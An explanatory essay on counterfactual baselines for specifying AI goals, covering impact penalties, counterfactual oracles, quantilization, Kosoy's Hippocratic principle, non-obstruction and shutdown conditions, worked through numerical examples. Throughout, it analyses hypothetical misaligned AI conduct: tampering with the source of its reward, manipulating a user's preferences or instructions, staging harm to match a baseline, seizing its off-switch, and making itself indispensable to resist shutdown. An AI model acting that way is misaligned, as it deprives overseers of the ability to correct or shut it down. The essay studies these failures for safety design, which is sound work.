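# Choosing a counterfactual baseline when the world without the AI is itself dangerous

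## What it means to define an AI's goal by the world without it

A counterfactual specification defines an AI's goal, or the limits on its conduct, by what would have happened, or what people would have decided, if the AI had not acted. One designer might penalise an AI for leaving the world different from a world in which it never started. Another might have the AI pursue whatever goal people would have settled on without its help. Both proposals need a baseline, meaning the world, or the probability distribution over worlds, against which the designer defines or judges the AI's conduct. The idea comes from the theory of very capable AI systems, which could do great damage if their goals were slightly wrong. It appeals because "what would have happened anyway" seems a neutral and harmless standard, but it may be neither, since the world without the AI could contain rival AIs, other catastrophes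 and permanent mistakes by humanity.

### Why designers look to a counterfactual

Goals written in plain words tend to fail when a powerful enough system pursues them. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the example of an AI whose goal is to cure one person's cancer. It could satisfy that goal by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. The designer can add clauses against killing, imprisonment, and loss of happiness or liberty, but the list has to grow as the AI finds more ways to affect the world.

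In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that such a list will always leave something out. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and an AI that adopted only ten of them would override the rest, perhaps keeping everyone safe at the expense of their freedom. He expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He proposed instead giving the AI a procedure for working out what humanity would decide.

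Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state such a procedure precisely, without claiming that it solved the problem of controlling AI. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the proposal, the designer models a single human brain mathematically and specifies an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's utility function, its scoring of outcomes, is whatever the brain comes up with. Like "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)", this definition is easy to write and very hard to compute. Armstrong's *A counterfactual and hypothetical note on AI safety design* (2015) gives the general motive, which is to replace problems like "define human happiness" with problems like "define counterfactuals", which should be fundamentally easier. On its face this is a sensible bet, because a definition of happiness has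 to get ethics right, whereas a counterfactual seems to require only a good model of cause and effect.

An AI that keeps asking people what they want, while also pursuing the goal it learns from them, has a reason to tamper with the answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who chooses a career by asking one parent and adopting the reply. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, so the child receives a reward of 10 if it ends up with that goal and 1 if it ends up with medicine. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", it maximises its reward by asking its mother. Since it already knew both answers, it learns nothing from asking and has in effect chosen its own goal.

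Removing the bias on average does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the reward so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. With or without the swap, "white wins" and "black wins" each have probability 1/2 of becoming the goal. The agent will still swap, because losing on purpose is far easier than winning.

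Armstrong and colleagues therefore ask for more: the right reward function should depend on the environment alone, and the agent's observations should only reveal it. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over environments μ,

where R is a reward function and h is the history of the agent's actions and observations. By acting, the agent can learn more about which μ it is in, but it cannot change which R goes with that μ. They also present a counterfactual method that gives any learning process this property. Applied to the child, the goal becomes the answer it would have heard under some fixed rule, say "ask the father", whichever parent it really asks. Going to the mother then gains it nothing.

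Outside such toy cases, it is less clear which answer deserves protection. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a user, Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy content at −100, but once converted he rates each further exposure at +100. Over three steps, an AI that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it converts him. Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this if he starts out sceptical, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts out as one. The model's "natural" Bob, the one who returns when the AI does nothing, serves as a baseline. Most readers will side with him, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics fits other stories in which the influence looks welcome. They compared eight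 notions of alignment and found flaws in all of them. Some encourage undesirable influence, while others are so cautious that in many settings the only optimal behaviour is to do nothing.

Defining an AI's goal by a counterfactual can prevent the AI from influencing the source of that goal. This is useful, but it does not make the source wise, and the AI can still influence the people themselves. An AI with no incentive to change users' opinions may still change them as a side effect of something else, a point raised in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Counterfactual control incentives*.

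*Aligned to whom?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, raises a more basic objection: the choice of values is moot at present because nobody can put any particular goal into an AI. If that is right, it also applies to goals defined by counterfactuals, since defining a goal this way specifies what the AI should aim at but not how to give it that aim.

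### The earliest statements of the idea

In 2004, Yudkowsky came close to defining an AI's goal by the world without it. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* frames this as a question about a counterfactual idealised self. The idealised people are better informed than real people, but the definition doesn't specify that the AI is absent from their world. Yudkowsky noticed that this leads to a regress, because the AI would predict what people will come to value while its own output would be one of the main forces shaping that future. He was still looking for a way to stop the regress, and one way is to remove the AI from the imagined future.

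The earliest explicit appeal to the AI's absence appears to be Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), which proposes that if an AI has little impact, then "a counterfactual world where the AI didn't exist" should differ little from the actual one. To make this counterfactual precise, the post describes a "master" AI that writes the source code of a "disciple" AI and sends it along a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The question "What if nobody had created the disciple?" then becomes "what if the event had erased the code?", and that event could physically happen. The master's penalty increases with the difference between its forecasts for the two cases.

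Christiano's post followed in April 2012 and concerned the other half of the idea, what people would decide in a specified hypothetical situation. In February 2013 Armstrong's *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* restated the low-impact requirement: the future should be roughly the same whether or not anyone turned the AI on. Armstrong and Levinstein, in a paper dated 2015, gave it a general form,

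U = u − μR,

where u is the AI's ordinary goal, R measures its impact relative to the world in which it never came on, and μ (here just a number) sets how heavily impact counts. By 2016 Armstrong was applying counterfactuals to the content of goals as well. In *Counterfactual do-what-I-mean*, an AI with the instruction "increase human happiness" does not interpret the words for itself. It follows the meaning that a pure learning algorithm, with no stake in the answer, would have arrived at.

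### Baselines and causal models

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had some event gone differently. It can leave unclear what else would have changed. Armstrong's *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* describes a juror whom the judge has told to reason as if the accused had never taken part in a certain brawl. If the juror supposes that there was no brawl, but still remembers a witness mentioning it, the best explanation may be a conspiracy to frame the accused, who must therefore be innocent. The judge did not intend that inference. A designer who writes "had the AI not acted" similarly needs to specify which event changes and what stays the same.

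A causal model makes this explicit. It consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a rule for how each variable depends on its causes. The smallest useful diagram here has three boxes. The first is the circumstances, which include the state of AI research, other developers' projects, political institutions, and existing pathogens and weapons. The second is the AI's action, and the third is W, the whole later history of the world. One arrow runs from the circumstances to the action, because the circumstances affect whether and when anyone builds the AI. Another runs from the action to W, and the last runs directly from the circumstances to W.

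To find the world without the AI, erase the arrow into the middle box, set that box to "no action" by hand, and run the model forward. *Stop button*, a 2021 post on shutting down AI systems, describes the same operation as running a simulation while constantly resetting one variable to a chosen value, whatever the rest of the program would have made it. The standard notation for the result, which uses the "do" operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is

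P(W | do(no action)),

the probability of each possible world W when the AI's action is set to none. (This can differ from P(W | no action), the beliefs one would hold on learning that the AI had failed to act, which is the simpler notion that Armstrong and Levinstein adopt.) The arrow from the circumstances to W survives the operation. Taking away one AI does not take away the other laboratories.

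It matters that the baseline is a probability distribution over histories and not a single history. A comment under Armstrong's 2012 post imagines a question-answering AI whose goal penalises any departure from the world without it. The AI answers "yes" to a query, and reading the word makes someone sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then escapes its confinement and destroys Florida, imitating a hurricane as closely as it can. A reply in the thread argued that the penalty compares the AI's beliefs about the world with and without it. Because weather is chaotic, a sneeze barely changes the forecast probability of a hurricane, so the AI has no difference to correct. This seems right for sneezes. But if the AI had answered a question about a vaccine, and could foresee that its answer would prevent a pandemic, the probabilities would change a great deal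 and the reply's argument would not apply.

### Three dangers and a numerical example

The dangers that the world without the AI may hold fall under three heads.

If this AI did not act, a powerful rival AI built by someone else might take control. In 2004 Yudkowsky already expected there to be many careless developers, with cheaper computing making their task easier each year. The danger is to be expected, because the knowledge and hardware that let one group build a very capable AI will usually let others build one too.

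A catastrophe of another kind may strike, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war that the AI could have helped to avert.

Humanity may also survive, keep control, and make a lasting bad choice. People might entrench an institution or values that they would have rejected after more thought, and then be unable to reverse the choice. Yudkowsky raised a similar concern when he asked which present practices later generations will see as we see slavery, which once seemed normal to those who lived with it. A bad choice is harder to recognise than a takeover or a pandemic because the people in that world may approve of it.

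A single numerical example will serve throughout. Score outcomes from 0, for the loss of everything worth having, to 1, for a good long-term future, and suppose that the world without the AI looks like this:

| Outcome if the AI does not act | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival AI takes control | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Another catastrophe strikes | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Humanity makes a lasting bad choice | 20% | 0.3 | 0.06 |
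| Good outcome | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.46 |

The expected value of the baseline is 0.46. The figures are illustrative, and the argument depends only on the bad rows having a substantial probability. In this example, the world without the AI ends in total loss two times in five.

If the designer keeps every row, an AI whose task is to make the world match this forecast has no reason to stop the rival. If the rival falters, the AI may have reason to stage the takeover itself, as with Florida. A penalty on impact also discourages the AI from stopping the rival, because preventing the takeover would shift 30 percentage points of probability. The amount of harm depends on whether the AI is meant to copy the baseline, consult the people in it, or treat it as a floor, but in all three cases the dangers become part of the definition of what the AI should do.

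If the designer instead removes the bad outcomes from the baseline, it looks better but no longer describes what would have happened without the AI. Deciding to exclude a takeover by a rival AI requires little moral theory, but excluding a lasting bad choice requires a view about which choices are bad. The designer turned to a counterfactual to avoid having to write that view down.

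## Deciding what the counterfactual is for

An AI can copy a counterfactual baseline by trying to bring that world about. It can consult the baseline by working out what people in that world would decide and then pursuing it. Or it can treat the baseline as a floor by rejecting any plan that would leave the world worse off than the baseline. These uses are easy to confuse because all three start from the same forecast, but they lead the AI to act very differently when the forecast contains a disaster.

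In the formulas below, B(w) is short for P(W = w | do(no action)), and π stands for the AI's plan.

### Copying

A copying AI chooses the plan that minimises

D(P(W | π), B),

where D measures the distance between two probability distributions. One standard measure is total variation distance: add up the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome, then halve the total. The distance is zero if the AI does nothing, or if it makes each outcome happen exactly as often as the forecast predicts. In the running example, either course leads to ruin 40% of the time, and the expected value stays at 0.46.

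A copying AI also turns down improvements. We can compare doing nothing with two other plans. One is a gamble that ends in either ruin or a good outcome. The other stops the rival and then leaves people to make their own choices, so 10 of the rival's 30 percentage points go to a lasting bad choice and 20 go to a good outcome, the same one-to-two ratio as before.

| Plan | Ruin | Lasting bad choice | Good outcome | Expected value | Distance from baseline |
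|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.46 | 0 |
| Gamble | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Stop the rival, then leave people to choose | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Stopping the rival has the highest value, yet it lies furthest from the baseline. A copier would rather take the gamble, which makes ruin more likely. That particular ranking depends on lumping all kinds of ruin together, and a finer measure could put the gamble further away. But doing nothing has a distance of zero under any measure, so the copier never has a reason to stop the rival. (An impact penalty is a milder form of copying, because a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the distance.)

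Copying makes more sense when the target is narrower than the whole world. For example, a designer could have an AI reproduce what a careful engineer would type, only faster. This AI would not stage a takeover to match a forecast, because the forecast covers only the engineer's keystrokes. It would also do no more about a rival than the engineer would.

### Consulting

A consulting AI maximises

Σ B(w) E[G_w(W′) | π], summed over worlds w,

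where G_w is the goal that people in world w would state, written as a score for each outcome, and W′ is the future of the actual world. People answer in the baseline, while the AI acts in the actual world. A disaster in the baseline therefore doesn't become a target. If the people there would want someone to stop the rival, the AI has a reason to stop it.

An answer is hard to get. In the example, free people can give one only in the last two rows of the baseline, which together make up 60%. In another 10% a catastrophe has struck, and in the remaining 30% a rival AI controls any answer. Even when free people can answer, in a third of those cases they have made a lasting bad choice and may well approve of it.

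Much then depends on how the AI combines the answers. Suppose it draws one world at random from the baseline and carries out the goal it finds there. It has a 40% chance of finding a goal worth 1 and a 20% chance of one worth 0.3. If the rival's goal and the missing answers are worth 0, the expected value is 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46, no better than copying.

Now suppose the AI adds up the answers, as the formula requires, but counts only those from free people. Suppose also that people in the good worlds give 1 to a good outcome and 0.3 to the lasting bad choice, while people in the bad-choice worlds give 1 to the bad choice and 0 to the good outcome. A certain good outcome scores 0.40, and a certain bad choice scores 0.40 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.32. The AI aims for the good outcome because the mistaken people are outnumbered, but moving five percentage points from the good row to the bad-choice row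 would reverse the result. The AI also had to ignore 40% of the baseline to get this result, which is already a way of editing the baseline.

Consulting is for finding out what the goal should be. A designer who already has a goal, and only wants the AI to accept corrections to it, can use a much narrower counterfactual. The 2026 paper *Corrigibility Transformation* scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if updates to that goal had been rejected. In simple navigation puzzles and in tests on language models writing code, systems with such goals accepted shutdown and goal changes, and still performed well when no update came. Because the AI stays active in this counterfactual and only the update fails, the designer doesn't have to work out what rivals would do without the AI.

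### Floors

An AI with a floor accepts a plan only if

E[V(W) | π] ≥ E[V(W) | do(no action)],

where V is the value of a world. In the example the right-hand side is 0.46. Doing nothing always passes, so a floor gives the AI permission to act but no reason to. If the AI is to stop the rival, the reason has to come from some other goal.

All three plans in the table pass, including the gamble. The gamble averages 0.50 because it loses the baseline's 0.06 from lasting bad choices but gains 0.10 from extra good outcomes. The floor compares only averages, so the gamble passes even though it raises the chance of ruin from 40% to 50%. A gamble with a 54% chance of ruin would also pass.

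The designer could add a cap that rules out any plan that makes ruin more likely than it is in the baseline. That would exclude the gamble and still allow the AI to stop the rival. But under both the cap and the floor, the AI may create more danger itself when the world without it is worse. Suppose the rival's chance of taking control were 65% and the chance of a good outcome only 5%. The baseline would be worth 0.11, the floor would allow a plan with an 89% chance of ruin, and the cap would allow one with a 75% chance.

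A floor also needs a V, which the designer turned to counterfactuals to avoid writing down. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) acknowledge a similar problem with two of their safety conditions, which contain the human's true utility function. If designers had that function, they could build an AI to maximise it. Two proposals try to avoid needing this function. One relies on the judgement of the AI's user, and the other sets a floor for many possible goals at once.

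### The Hippocratic principle

In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed the Hippocratic principle. As Byrnes (2021) reports in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, it requires that an AI not make things worse, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, than if the user handled them alone.

Kosoy argues for the principle by considering someone who has a Hippocratic AI and can either run it or keep thinking about better designs. The user could keep thinking alone, so the principle implies that running the AI is at least as good, as far as the user can tell. This seems right, but it is a modest result when the user's prospects without the AI are worth 0.46. One comment under Byrnes's post makes the related point that the world before very capable AI already has plenty of safety problems.

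The formal version is stricter than a floor on the average. Let υ range over the environments that the user and the AI might be in, and let V be value as the user sees it. Kosoy requires

E_υ[ max(0, E[V | user alone, υ] − E[V | AI, υ]) ] ≤ ε

for a small ε, whenever one chooses to measure the outcome. Because of the "max", gains in one environment cannot pay for losses in another.

Even with the same odds, whether the gamble passes depends on whether the AI's model treats the user's fate as settled but unknown or as a matter of chance. If each row of the example is a separate environment, the user's fate is already settled. In the environment where the user would have reached a good outcome alone, the gamble replaces a value of 1 with a value of 0.5. That environment has a probability of 40%, so the left-hand side is 0.20 and the gamble fails. If there is instead one environment in which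 the four outcomes occur by chance, the user's expected value is 0.46 without the gamble and 0.50 with it, so the gamble passes.

If the AI judges outcomes by the user's beliefs, the designer doesn't have to define value, but the user's mistakes can distort the AI's decisions. For example, a plan might stop the rival and turn its share of the baseline into good outcomes, but carry a 10% risk of a fatal accident in cases that would otherwise have ended well. The plan is worth 0.46 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.66, a clear improvement over the baseline's 0.46. But if the user puts the rival's chances at 5% instead of 30%, and gives the other 25 points to the good outcome, she expects 0.71 without the plan and 0.66 with it, so the AI must not carry it out.

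Her values can also mislead the AI. If she would approve of the lasting bad choice after making it, she counts it as a success. She then values the baseline at 0.60, and a plan that leads straight to that choice gets a perfect score.

### Hippocratic timeline-driven learning

Kosoy also sketched an algorithm meant to satisfy the principle, which she called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. (She later decided that the first version was not entirely right and posted a better one.)

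The user and the AI share one output channel, such as a keyboard, so each can take the same actions as the other. At every step the AI either acts or delegates, which means handing the keyboard to the user. The user has a hard task, such as Kosoy's example of building a defence against hostile AI. As she works, she keeps updating a timeline, which serves as the baseline. It gives the probability that she will have succeeded or failed by various future times if she carries on alone from now on. In Byrnes's illustration, she might give herself a 0.01% chance of succeeding within the hour, a 0.01% chance of failing, and a 99.98% chance of still being at work.

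At first the AI often delegates to the user. By watching her, it learns what she tends to do and which of her actions lead her to report better prospects afterwards. It will probably become better at predicting this than she is. Things could go badly wrong if the AI then took the obvious next step, which is to take over the keyboard and do whatever raises her reports most.

Some actions are traps, meaning that their effects can't be undone, so the AI can't safely learn about them by trial and error. Delegation helps because the AI keeps to actions that it is fairly confident the user might take herself. But users sometimes take such irreversible actions too. Byrnes imagines a user who survives a round of Russian roulette, after which the AI treats signing her up for more as acceptable. The AI might also raise the user's reports by clouding her judgement. Kosoy counts such corruption as failure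 at the task, so the user's estimate of her own chance of failing covers it as well.

The algorithm therefore has the AI optimise only a little and for a short time. The AI draws a few samples, say five, from its model of what the user would do over the next hour. It picks the one it expects to lead to her best report at the end of the hour. When the hour is up, it looks at her new timeline and decides again.

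Suppose she correctly estimates a 1% chance of disaster in the next hour. Each sample has a 1% chance of being disastrous. In the worst case, the AI always scores a disastrous sample highest, so one among the five is enough to cause a disaster. The chance of this is at most 5 × 1% = 5%, or about 4.9% (1 − 0.99^5) if the samples are independent. The other 95% of the time, the AI probably does much better than she would have. If the AI can show that the gain outweighs the added risk, it takes the keyboard. Otherwise, it delegates.

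The general method is called quantilization. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a quantilizer as an agent that ranks the options in some base distribution, such as human demonstrations, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so a q of one fifth gives the same factor of five. With q = 1 the agent copies the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it picks the best option in it.

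If the user's own risk is 20%, the bound becomes 5 × 20% = 100%, which is true of any plan. The top fifth of her options, as the AI ranks them, might all be disasters. Five independent samples lower the worst case to 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, but that is still more than three times her risk alone.

Kosoy assumes that the hostile AI is not imminent and that the user expects to fail eventually rather than soon. In a world with rivals, the guarantee depends heavily on that assumption. If the user reports a 20% chance of failing within the hour because a rival may strike, the guarantee disappears, even though nothing anyone types would change the risk. Choosing among five samples multiplies only the dangers that depend on the choice, but a single reported figure combines these with all the others.

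Small risks also add up. Suppose the user's prospects on her own are worth 0.46, and each hour under the AI carries the worst-case 5% chance of ruin. For her to stay above the floor, her prospects after surviving the first hour must be worth at least 0.46 / 0.95, or about 0.484. After she survives fifteen hours, they must be worth about 0.99. A sixteenth hour would put her below the floor, because prospects can't be worth more than 1. At the 0.01% hourly risk in Byrnes's illustration, the same calculation allows more than 1,500 hours.

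All these figures depend on the user knowing her own risks. If she estimates 1% and the true risk is 4%, the worst case is 20%. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the scheme still needs people to behave conveniently, for instance by giving well-calibrated estimates. Kosoy agreed, and said she starts with strong assumptions and then weakens them. This scheme drops an assumption from one of her earlier ones, that the user never enters a trap.

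Some experimental evidence suggests that quantilizers can fall below the baseline in practice. Carey tested them on three simulated tasks (a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game), each with a misleading score. In all three, agents that maximised the score did badly at the real task, and quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers did substantially better than plain imitation of the human demonstrations only on the hopping robot task, and only at q = 0.01. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation, the baseline they were supposed to improve on. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, and it assumes an exact quantilizer with full knowledge of the base distribution, whereas Carey's had to learn from a limited set of demonstrations.

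Staying close to the user also limits what the AI can achieve. In Kosoy's chess example, such an AI would keep steering towards positions that the user considers good but would need luck to reach. It would play far better than the user but worse than an engine free to choose any move. She concedes that an AI built this way might not be able to compete with an unconstrained one. In the running example, it might be unable to do much about the 30% row, the largest danger in the table.

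Byrnes's main objection concerns how the AI learns the baseline. If the user is about to type a new research idea, the AI can predict how the idea will turn out only by first having it and working through its consequences. Byrnes argues that this takes a system that sets itself subgoals and learns which of its own thoughts are fruitful, and that such a system would by default find it useful to seize control of its off-switch. The danger would then arise while the AI was still forecasting, before any floor applied. Kosoy agreed that the AI would need to direct its own thinking in this way, but said that she was already trying to formalise this and did not think it undermined her approach.

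### Non-obstruction

Alex Turner's notion of non-obstruction, from 2020, sets a floor for many goals at once. Let S be a set of goals that people might have. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in S.

V_P(on) is how well people could expect to achieve P, if they wanted P, with the AI switched on. V_P(off) is the same with the AI switched off. In Turner's toy game, people on their own can get either doughnuts or dogs, and an AI can get them pancakes. If the AI always delivers pancakes, it obstructs everyone who would have preferred doughnuts or dogs.

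In the running example, suppose there is a second possible goal whose supporters see the "bad choice" as the good outcome and the "good outcome" as the mistake. Suppose also that people who held this goal would do as well by it as they do by the first, so that each goal is worth 0.46 with the AI off. An AI that forces through the first goal's good outcome 90% of the time, with ruin otherwise, gives the second goal only 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.27. This is below 0.46, so the AI obstructs the second goal. An AI that stops the rival and then leaves people to choose raises both goals to 0.69. Of the floors considered so far, this one most strongly favours protecting people over deciding for them.

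Turner meant non-obstruction to explain why people want corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets them correct it and does not manipulate them. He did not mean it as a rule for an AI to compute. Unlike Kosoy's principle, it concerns what would really happen, whatever the user believes. The plan worth 0.66 passes Turner's test for the goal in the table, even though the Hippocratic AI had to turn it down because the user underrated the rival. Kosoy connected the two ideas by saying that a Hippocratic AI must be non-obstructive at every moment, for all the goals and beliefs the user might plausibly have, given what the AI knows.

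Turner saw that a dangerous baseline causes a problem here. If a hostile AI is about to kill everyone in the "off" world, people can achieve almost nothing there whatever their goals, so an AI that kills them first would count as obstructing nobody. He replied that "off" should be read sensibly, as what people could achieve by their own efforts over a limited period, such as a month or a year. This reading also excludes the possibility that they start another copy of the AI. A short period keeps the hostile AI out of the comparison because it ends before that AI arrives. But it also leaves out the slower effects of the AI being judged, and much of what people want from the future takes longer than a year.

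Giving every goal its own floor can also block good trades. Suppose people do not know whether they want P or Q. Left alone, they would follow a course that is ideal for Q but achieves only 40% of what is possible for P. The AI knows of another course that is 99% as good for Q and far better for P. If telling people about it would make them switch, the AI could not tell them under a strict floor, because Q would lose 1%. Turner suggested allowing a small margin. If the AI had to preserve only 98% of each goal's baseline value, it could tell them.

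Carey and Everitt formalized non-obstruction as a condition about shutdown. Their baseline is the expected value of shutting the AI down, which the AI must at least match under a range of changes to what the person wants. In one example, a chatbot manipulates the user's instructions and then does the opposite of what they say, so it ends the conversation exactly when it should. If the user comes to care only about obedience, the chatbot scores −1, while shutting it down scores 0. The chatbot therefore obstructs the user with the new preferences, even though it served the original ones well.

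They call a person vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting the AI continue would be worse than shutting it down. They then prove that an AI is non-obstructive, under every change of goals that leaves the person vigilant, if and only if it ensures her vigilance and always obeys a request to shut down.

This leaves a loophole, because the comparison with shutdown comes after the AI has had time to change the world. Suppose the world would have been worth 0.46 if the AI had never started, but the AI has made itself essential to the electricity supply, so shutting it down now would leave a world worth 0.20. A policy worth 0.30 passes, and a vigilant person rightly leaves the AI running, although everyone would have been better off if it had never started. To close the loophole, Carey and Everitt add a condition called caution, which requires that the expected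 value of shutting the AI down not fall below a fixed neutral level. If that level is 0.46, the AI fails because shutting it down is worth only 0.20.

A dangerous baseline makes the neutral level awkward to choose. An AI that holds off a rival becomes hard to do without just by doing its job. The world is worth 0.69 while the AI runs, and if shutting it down lets the rival return, the value drops back to 0.46. If the neutral level is 0.46, this AI counts as cautious. A designer who thinks a world worth 0.46 is too poor to call neutral might choose 0.60 instead, and the same AI would then fail. To pass, it would have to make the protection continue after it is shut down, perhaps by permanently dismantling the rival's project, so the stricter standard could push the AI towards more drastic action.

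## Defining the event "the AI did not act"

A formula that contains do(no action) doesn't specify which event counts as no action. An AI might fail to act because nobody invented it, because it was never started, because it ran but produced no output, or because its output was lost on the way. A designer has to pick one of these as the non-action event, the event that defines "the AI did not act". The choice matters mostly because people would know different things about the AI in each case, and so would act differently.

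### Four candidate events

| Event | What people know | What they probably do next |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody invents the AI | Nothing about its design | Carry on with other research |
| The AI exists but fails to start | They have a finished system and a failed launch | Look for the fault and try again |
| The AI starts but outputs nothing | They have a running system that does not respond | Inspect it, retrain it or replace it |
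| The AI answers, but the answer vanishes before anyone reads it | The system works and one answer is missing | Ask again, or manage without the answer |

The "never invented" baseline has the earliest branch point, the moment at which the counterfactual world departs from the actual one. The forecast has to begin years before the launch, and the designer has to decide why the AI was never invented. The researchers might have taken other jobs, or their approach might have failed, and these lead to different worlds. The project also publishes papers, hires people and buys computer chips before the launch. On the AI's first day, the world would already differ from the baseline because of things the AI had not done, and an impact penalty would give it a reason to reverse them.

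With a failed start, the two worlds are identical until launch, and the event is easier to define than non-existence. In the discussion under Armstrong's *Acausal trade barriers*, a commenter objected that any reference to the AI's absence requires defining what counts as the AI. The discussion arrived at a button press that fails to turn the AI on, which is very unlikely but physically possible. The drawback is that people still own a system that almost worked.

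Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, also consider an AI that runs but only ever takes an action that people would regard as doing nothing, such as outputting an empty string. If T moves the world forward one step under this null action, and s₀ is the starting state, the baseline after t steps is Tᵗ(s₀). This is convenient because the designer only has to mark one of the AI's actions as null. But people may read meaning into silence. If doctors ask whether a drug is safe and get a blank reply, some will take it as a warning and others as a fault. An AI that falls silent halfway through its work may also leave other programs running. Carey and Everitt deal with this by counting an AI as shut down only when any subagents (other AI systems working on its behalf) have also shut down.

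The lost answer comes from work on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle that earns a reward when its predictions come true has a reason to phrase them so that they fulfil themselves. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a "counterfactual oracle" without this incentive. Occasionally, with some small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone and sends it to an automated judge, which pays a reward if the answer was correct. The rest of the time people read the answer and the oracle earns nothing. Its reward is

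R′ = I_E R,

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. Since only unread answers can earn anything, the oracle predicts the world in which nobody reads its answer.

A dangerous baseline does no harm for this purpose. In the running example, the oracle would report a 10% chance of a pandemic or similar catastrophe, which is the chance in a world without its warning. People who read the warning can then try to prevent the catastrophe.

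The erasure can be hypothetical. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the oracle with a twin network, a causal diagram of the actual world joined to one of the world where nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second diagram. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) uses a slightly different design, in which erasures occur only in the model the AI uses for planning. A real erasure occasionally deprives people of an answer but gives the judge a real outcome to check. Erasing only in a model avoids that loss, but makes the result depend on the model's accuracy.

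### Conditioning and intervening

Even with the event fixed, there are different ways to suppose that it happened. Say that war has a prior probability of 5%. Power cuts and emergency orders keep the AI off with probability 50% in wartime, and ordinary faults keep it off with probability 1% in peacetime. The four possibilities are as follows.

| | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|
| War | 2.5% | 2.5% |
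| Peace | 94.05% | 0.95% |

Conditioning means updating on the AI being off. It discards the "on" column and rescales what remains, so the probability of war becomes 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.95), or about 72%. Intervening means switching the AI off by hand in the model. Since switching off an AI does not start a war, the probability of war stays at 5%.

The gap greatly affects the AI's conduct. Suppose that war makes up half of the 10% catastrophe row in the running example. The intervened baseline is still worth 0.46. The peaceful worlds average 0.46 / 0.95, or about 0.48, so the conditioned baseline is worth only about 0.275 × 0.48 = 0.13. An AI with its floor at 0.13 could accept a plan with an 86% chance of ruin. A copying AI would do worse still. It can infer from the fact that it is running that the chance of war is only 2.5 / (2.5 + 94.05), or 2.6%, so it would have to start a war to match a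 forecast of 72%.

The 2.6% figure is also a candidate for the baseline. The designer would calculate 5% before launch, but "what would have happened" normally means what would have happened given everything we now know, including that the AI did start. The causal models that Carey and Everitt use allow this reading. In these models, chance fixes the background conditions, and an intervention replaces the rule for one variable without changing those conditions. The AI can first learn about the background conditions from its own successful start and then suppose itself switched off, which gives a 2.6% probability of war. The difference between 5% and 2.6% is small compared with 72%, but a formal specification has to use one of the two.

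The effect of an intervention also depends on the direction of causation, which the table of probabilities does not show. In one version of Armstrong's juror example, from *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, the accused has a gang tattoo and everyone in the gang took part in the brawl. He may have joined the brawl because he was in the gang, or the brawl may have been the initiation that made him a member. The evidence fits both explanations, but deleting the brawl removes his membership only if it was his initiation. Similarly, if the AI's absence led an aggressor to attack, every number in the table could be the same, but switching the AI off by hand would raise the probability of war to 72% after all.

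There are places where only an intervention will do. Carey and Everitt require an obedient AI to shut down with certainty when a request to shut down is set by hand:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

where H = 0 is the request and S = 0 is the shutdown. A weaker condition asks only that the AI never in fact keeps running after a request. An AI that talks its user out of ever making one would meet the weaker condition without being prepared to obey.

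### Imaging

Philosophers also use an operation called imaging. In its simplest form, it moves the probability of each world where the event doesn't happen to the most similar world where it does. In the war example, the 2.5% probability of war with the AI on moves to war with the AI off, and the 94.05% probability of peace with the AI on moves to peace with the AI off. The probability of war is then 5%, the same as under intervention.

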